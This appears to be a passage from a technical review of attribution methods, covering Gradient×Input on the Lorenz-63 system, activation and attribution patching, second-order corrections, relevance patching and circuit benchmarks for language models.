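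The removal test also ranked pixels by absolute score, so it removed pixels with large negative scores early, even though removing them should raise the logit. This penalises methods whose signs are informative, and may penalise some more than others. The comparison does not show where Gradient×Input itself would rank.

### A test against known equations

Photographs come with no correct answer for how much each pixel contributed. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a study from August 2026, gets closer to one with the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known exactly. The state has three variables, x, y and z, and the standard equations are:

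- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The researchers trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They also computed the derivatives of the true forecast directly from the equations, to use as references for the attribution methods. They compared the plain gradient with the derivatives themselves, Gradient×Input with each derivative multiplied by the value of its variable, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline.

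They compared all the scores at 500 states, for each of the three inputs and three outputs. Each group of methods agreed best with the reference built in the same way. For the attribution methods, 90% to 100% of the signs matched, and the correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.86 to 0.99, excluding LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Against the reference for the other attribution group, the correlation between sizes fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, though 65% to 76% of the signs still matched.

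Plain sensitivities were almost uncorrelated with the group that includes Gradient×Input and LRP, with signed correlations from −0.08 to 0.02. Multiplying the gradient by the input produces a different quantity here rather than a cleaner picture of the same one. Between the system's two lobes, the gradients with respect to x and y peak, but x and y are close to zero, so the products of gradient and input are small.

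Gradient×Input had a signed correlation of 0.95 with both LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0). The γ and αβ versions applied their own rule in only one layer and used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in the rest. Using the αβ rule in a single layer was therefore enough to weaken the agreement considerably.

The matched reference also multiplies a derivative by the variable's value, so the high agreement with it shows that the network's derivatives resemble the true ones, but not that multiplying them by the state is the right way to measure a contribution. The choice of zero point, for example, affects both the network's scores and the reference. In the original coordinates, the state (0, 0, 0) is an equilibrium that the system never visits once it has settled into its usual motion. After standardisation, zero is the average state, which may not occur either.

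The choice of reference value can change the sign of a score. In the equation for dy/dt, the derivative of dy/dt with respect to z is −10 at x = 10 and z = 20, so z's score is 20 × (−10) = −200. If we measure z from a reference value of 25 instead of 0, its score is (20 − 25) × (−10) = 50. The equation and the state are the same, but z now appears to speed up the growth of y instead of slowing it down.

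For six of the seven methods, the explanations matched their own reference least well inside the lobes, where the motion is stable and the network's forecasts were most accurate. Small errors do not grow quickly there, so a network can predict well even if it has learned the wrong derivatives. In that case, the mismatch need not be a failure of the explanation, because scores that depart from the physics may describe the network correctly.

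## Scoring hidden units in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to score hidden units rather than input words, because they are looking for the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour. They can check a unit's score directly by overwriting its activation and measuring how the output changes. This experiment, called activation patching, takes too long to run on every unit of a large model, so researchers often estimate its result with a form of Gradient×Activation.

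### Activation patching

The correct next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and usually measure performance by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

To find the units responsible, they compare the prompt with a second one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the correct answer is "John". Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, define a unit's effect by the following procedure:

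1. Run the model on the second prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value. Later layers then work with the altered activation.
3. Record the change in the logit difference, and average it over many pairs of prompts.

A large drop indicates that the unit carries information about which name should come next. A unit with the same activation for both prompts gets an effect of zero, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures.

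Patching requires a separate run of the model for each unit. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them on one pair of prompts takes 144 runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, so 100 pairs take about 102,000 runs for the heads and 46 million for the neurons. Patching each token position separately takes even more runs.

### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

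Write M for the logit difference, a for a unit's activation on the first prompt and a′ for its activation on the second. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). The first-order Taylor approximation gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

where the derivative is the one on the first prompt. This estimate is attribution patching. One backward pass supplies the derivatives for all units at once, so a pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are.

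If we patch in zero instead of a value from another prompt, then a′ = 0 and the estimate is −a · ∂M/∂a, which is Gradient×Activation with the sign reversed.

In the example network, take (3, 1) as the first input and (1, 3) as the second. The hidden activations are (3, 4, 0) for the first and (0, 4, 2) for the second:

| Unit | Gradient×Activation | Estimated effect of patching in zero | Estimated effect of patching in the second input's value |
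|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 9 | −9 | −9 |
| h₂ | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All these estimates are exact because the output is an affine function of the hidden units, but they differ between the two baselines. h₂ contributes −4 to the output, but its activation is the same for both inputs, so it contributes nothing to the difference between their outputs. h₃ is inactive at the first input, so it contributes nothing there, but switching it on would raise the output by 4.

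### The units that researchers score

The same formula works for any activation inside the network. If the unit is a vector, the product becomes a dot product between the change in the vector and the gradient. Four kinds of unit are common in language models:

- **Neurons** are single entries of an MLP's hidden layer. Researchers score them either before or after the activation function.
- **Attention heads** each add a vector to a token's representation, based on the tokens they attend to.
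- **The residual stream** is the vector that represents a token between layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so patching it replaces everything that earlier layers have computed at that position.
- **Sparse-autoencoder features** come from a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. A feature's score is the change in its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it.

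Zero is a natural baseline for these features, since a feature with a value of zero is absent. But a sparse autoencoder does not reproduce the model's activations exactly. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the part the autoencoder missed from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model, the model's performance on a grammar task fell sharply.

### Saturation, cancellation and AtP\*

Saturation can make attribution patching miss an important unit. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and its weight on the first is the sigmoid of a score s. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If patching changes s to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.030. A ranking based on this estimate would probably miss the unit that controls s.

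The estimate's error also depends on the direction of the patch. For a single ReLU, moving the pre-activation from 3 to −1 lowers the output by 3, but the estimate is a drop of 4. Moving it from −1 to 3 raises the output by 3, but the estimate is 0 because the ReLU starts inactive. Researchers patch activations from the altered prompt into the original run or the reverse, and the estimates can fail for different units in each direction.

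An important unit can also score zero because its effects along different paths cancel, as with x₁ at (1, 1.2) in the example network.

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching, in 2024. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, credit them with identifying two causes of failure: cancellation, and patches that move a unit into a different activation region. They describe AtP\* as correcting for the softmax in attention and suppressing gradient contributions from components whose region changes. They found no official implementation, so they wrote their own and tested it on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. The relative error for attention heads fell from 4.4% with attribution patching to 2.9% with AtP\*. For neurons before the activation function, it fell only from 35.2% to 33.8%.

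An average error does not show how many important units a method misses, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well AtP\* prevents false negatives. Rankings of methods also depend on the measure. GIM, another method that changes the softmax's backward pass, reduced the error for heads to 2.6% in the same test. But when Zhang and Wang looked only at the five heads with the largest true effects, GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

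### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang divide the error of attribution patching into two parts. With δ = a′ − a for the change in activation and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, the exact effect is

M(a′) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second is quadratic in δ, and the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in magnitude, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path from a to a′.

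For example, let M(a) = a³ and patch a from 2 to 1. The true effect is 1 − 8 = −7. Attribution patching gives 12 × (−1) = −12. The quadratic term adds ½ × 12 × (−1)² = 6, which brings the estimate to −6 and leaves a remainder of −1. Dividing the patch into K equal steps and adding the quadratic term at each step reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With two steps, the estimate is −6.75 and the remainder is −0.25.

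A program can compute the quadratic term without building the whole Hessian, which would be enormous. It takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiates the result in one extra backward pass to get the vector Hδ. The dot product of δ and Hδ gives the quadratic term.

In a ReLU network, this second-order correction does not change the estimate for a logit, because the second derivatives are zero within each linear region. In the example network, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 6 with or without the correction. Dividing the patch into five steps reduces the prediction to 4.8, but only because the gradient is then measured at several points. Zhang and Wang assume that the output has continuous second derivatives, which holds for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B because their activation functions are smooth. Their main tests use these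 two models and Pythia-410M.

In one set of tests, they replaced a token of a factual prompt with a random one and compared the estimates with activation patching. The median relative errors were:

| Model | Unit | Attribution patching | With quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | Neurons before the activation function | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 42.1% | 14.2% |
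| Gemma-2-2B | Attention heads | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-410M | Neurons before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Neurons after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |

Scoring neurons after the activation function avoids most of the error without any correction. Errors are largest for the residual stream, as expected, since patching it replaces a token's whole representation.

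Patching in zero is closest to Gradient×Activation. It gave a median error of 13.2% for GPT-2 on the IOI task and 19.2% for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. Adding the quadratic term reduced these errors to 2.2% and 4.1%. Patching in activations from another prompt gave smaller errors than patching in zero, at 4.9% and 17.0% respectively.

Medians over all units include many units that hardly matter, so Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided their average error by the range of the true effects. On the IOI task with GPT-2, this error fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one correction and to 3.0% with five steps. On factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B, it fell less, from 51.7% to 43.2% with one correction and to 40.7% with five steps. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

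Approximation error does not easily explain the remaining errors. Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points on the path grows, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimates and the patching experiment measured slightly different things, or that the calculation has some other source of error.

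Exact activation patching takes less compute than the version of Integrated Gradients that Zhang and Wang compare with their own correction. Patching needs one forward pass per head, while this version of Integrated Gradients needs ten forward and ten backward passes per head to approximate the same number. Zhang and Wang estimate that running it for each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days of GPU time per task, which makes the compute saved by their correction look larger than it would in a comparison with activation patching.

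The correction saves time only if one calculation covers all heads. The paper's appendix does this by differentiating the sum over all heads of gradient times δ, then splitting the result by head. This adds interactions between heads, which do not belong in the effect of patching a single head. For example, suppose M = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, and both activations are to be patched to zero. Patching a alone changes M by −6, and attribution patching already gives −6. The combined calculation adds ½ × (−2) × (−3) = 3 and returns −3. The results in the table suggest that the correction usually helps anyway, but the bound on the remainder does not apply to the combined calculation.

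The quadratic term may be most useful for identifying unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, with high values marking doubtful estimates. In the attention example above, the score is about 6, which correctly marks the first-order estimate as doubtful, but the corrected estimate of −0.21 is still far from the true −0.995. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those had such a large error.

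For example, one head in GPT-2's fifth layer detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flags the head, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

### Relevance patching

RelP, or relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. LRP writes a unit's relevance as its activation times a coefficient ρ, and RelP scores the unit as

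(a′ − a) · ρ

In a ReLU network with LRP-0 in every layer, ρ is the gradient, so RelP and attribution patching are the same method. Any advantage RelP has in a transformer must come from the layers where the two differ. In RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use LRP-0 for linear layers, treat the divisor of each normalization layer as constant, and apply the identity rule to activation functions. They add the half rule for Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gated MLPs. They use no special rule for attention.

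They tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with eight models. For each kind of unit, they computed the correlation between the estimated effects and those from activation patching:

| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
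| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

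The GPT-2 Large result in the abstract, where RelP raises the correlation for MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956, is the most extreme case. Across the eight models, the median correlation for MLP outputs is about 0.50 with the gradient and 0.96 with RelP. For attention outputs, the gradient already does well on six of the eight models, and on GPT-2 Small it does slightly better than RelP. Both methods do much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the high correlations on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

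A few very large errors can bring a correlation close to zero, so the 0.006 for GPT-2 Large does not mean that the gradient was wrong about every MLP. Heatmaps in the RelP paper show that the gradient's estimates are especially inaccurate for the first MLP. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and co-authored the RelP paper, had earlier found that linear approximations can be unstable in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, which acts as an extension of the word embedding. He attributed the poor results in the residual stream mainly to large activations and the normalization layers.

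Treating the divisor as constant can make the gradient estimate more accurate. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the vector (3, 4) gave a first output of 0.85. Suppose the second prompt's vector is (5, 0), which has the same length and therefore the same divisor. Patching it in raises the first output by 0.57, to 1.41. The gradient estimate of the increase is 0.91, because it treats the divisor as if it kept changing at its initial rate. Holding the divisor constant gives exactly the right increase.

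If we instead set only the second entry to zero, the first output again rises by 0.57. The gradient now gives a close prediction of 0.54, while holding the divisor constant predicts no change. Prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably produce vectors of similar length, which favours RelP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not report any tests that patched in zeros, so their results do not show that LRP coefficients would improve Gradient×Activation with its usual baseline.

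Another experiment compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on Pythia-70M, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". It used 300 sentences to select sparse-autoencoder features and 100 others to test the selection. The test replaced all features outside the selection with their average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Features chosen by RelP did about as well as those chosen by Integrated Gradients with 10 steps, with a fraction of the computation. RelP did somewhat better when the units were neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

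### From single effects to circuits

If a score that takes little compute correlates highly with activation patching, it predicts the effect of changing one unit and letting the rest of the network respond. But researchers are usually looking for a circuit, a small set of units that together produce the behaviour. The effects of single units may not add up to the effect of a set, as with the input features in the Sensitivity-n test.

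In the example network with input (3, 1), activation patching x₁ alone with its value from (1, 3) lowers the output by 4, and patching x₂ alone lowers it by 8. Attribution patching gives exactly the same changes, −4 and −8. But patching both inputs together lowers the output by only 5, because h₁ and h₃ respond differently when both inputs change.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests whole sets of units. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, with four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring units, replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt and measures the logit difference. It rescales this difference so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every unit replaced scores 0. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of the rescaled difference against the share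 of units kept, from 0.1% to 100%.

Arora and colleagues use this benchmark to test Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking of units by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random number of units to keep, partly replaces the others and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. If training stopped after the first gradient, the ranking would be based on activation differences times gradients, as in attribution patching. Further training lets the ranking account for how units interact. The method leads the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

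In the paper's own tests, it also beat every baseline significantly, including exact patching of one unit at a time. So even a perfect estimate of single-unit effects would not give the best circuits by this measure.

Arora and colleagues point out serious flaws in this measure. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 means the selected units produce a logit difference several times larger than the model's own. Removing units that work against the correct answer can have this effect. The score also gives half its weight to circuits that keep at least 50% of the units, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from those circuits. Arora and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which counts how often the circuit's logit difference still favors the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution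 scores either higher than Integrated Gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of unit.

The gradient-based methods that did poorly on MIB ranked attention heads in much the same way as Matryoshka Attribution, but ranked MLP blocks differently. This fits the results for RelP, where gradient estimates were usually good for attention outputs and poor for MLP outputs.

### Consistency and specificity

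If a circuit explains how a model does a task, it should contain mostly the same units from one example to the next and matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. They scored units with RelP and with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over points between the two prompts.

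For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits:

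| Units | Method | Median share of an example's circuit in the task's circuit | Extra drop from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can easily matter for every task without doing the same thing in each.

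Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. The overlap is still well above chance, since with random selection almost no neuron would appear in half of the examples. Some of the variation may arise because the model uses different neurons for different sums or questions, and some may be noise in the scores. Li and Subramani cannot separate the two because they did not patch each neuron directly. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

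The two scoring methods also disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same example. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in at least one of the circuits. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of 10% of the units each. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The circuits therefore depended more on the method than on the task, even though both methods are meant to approximate the same patching experiment.
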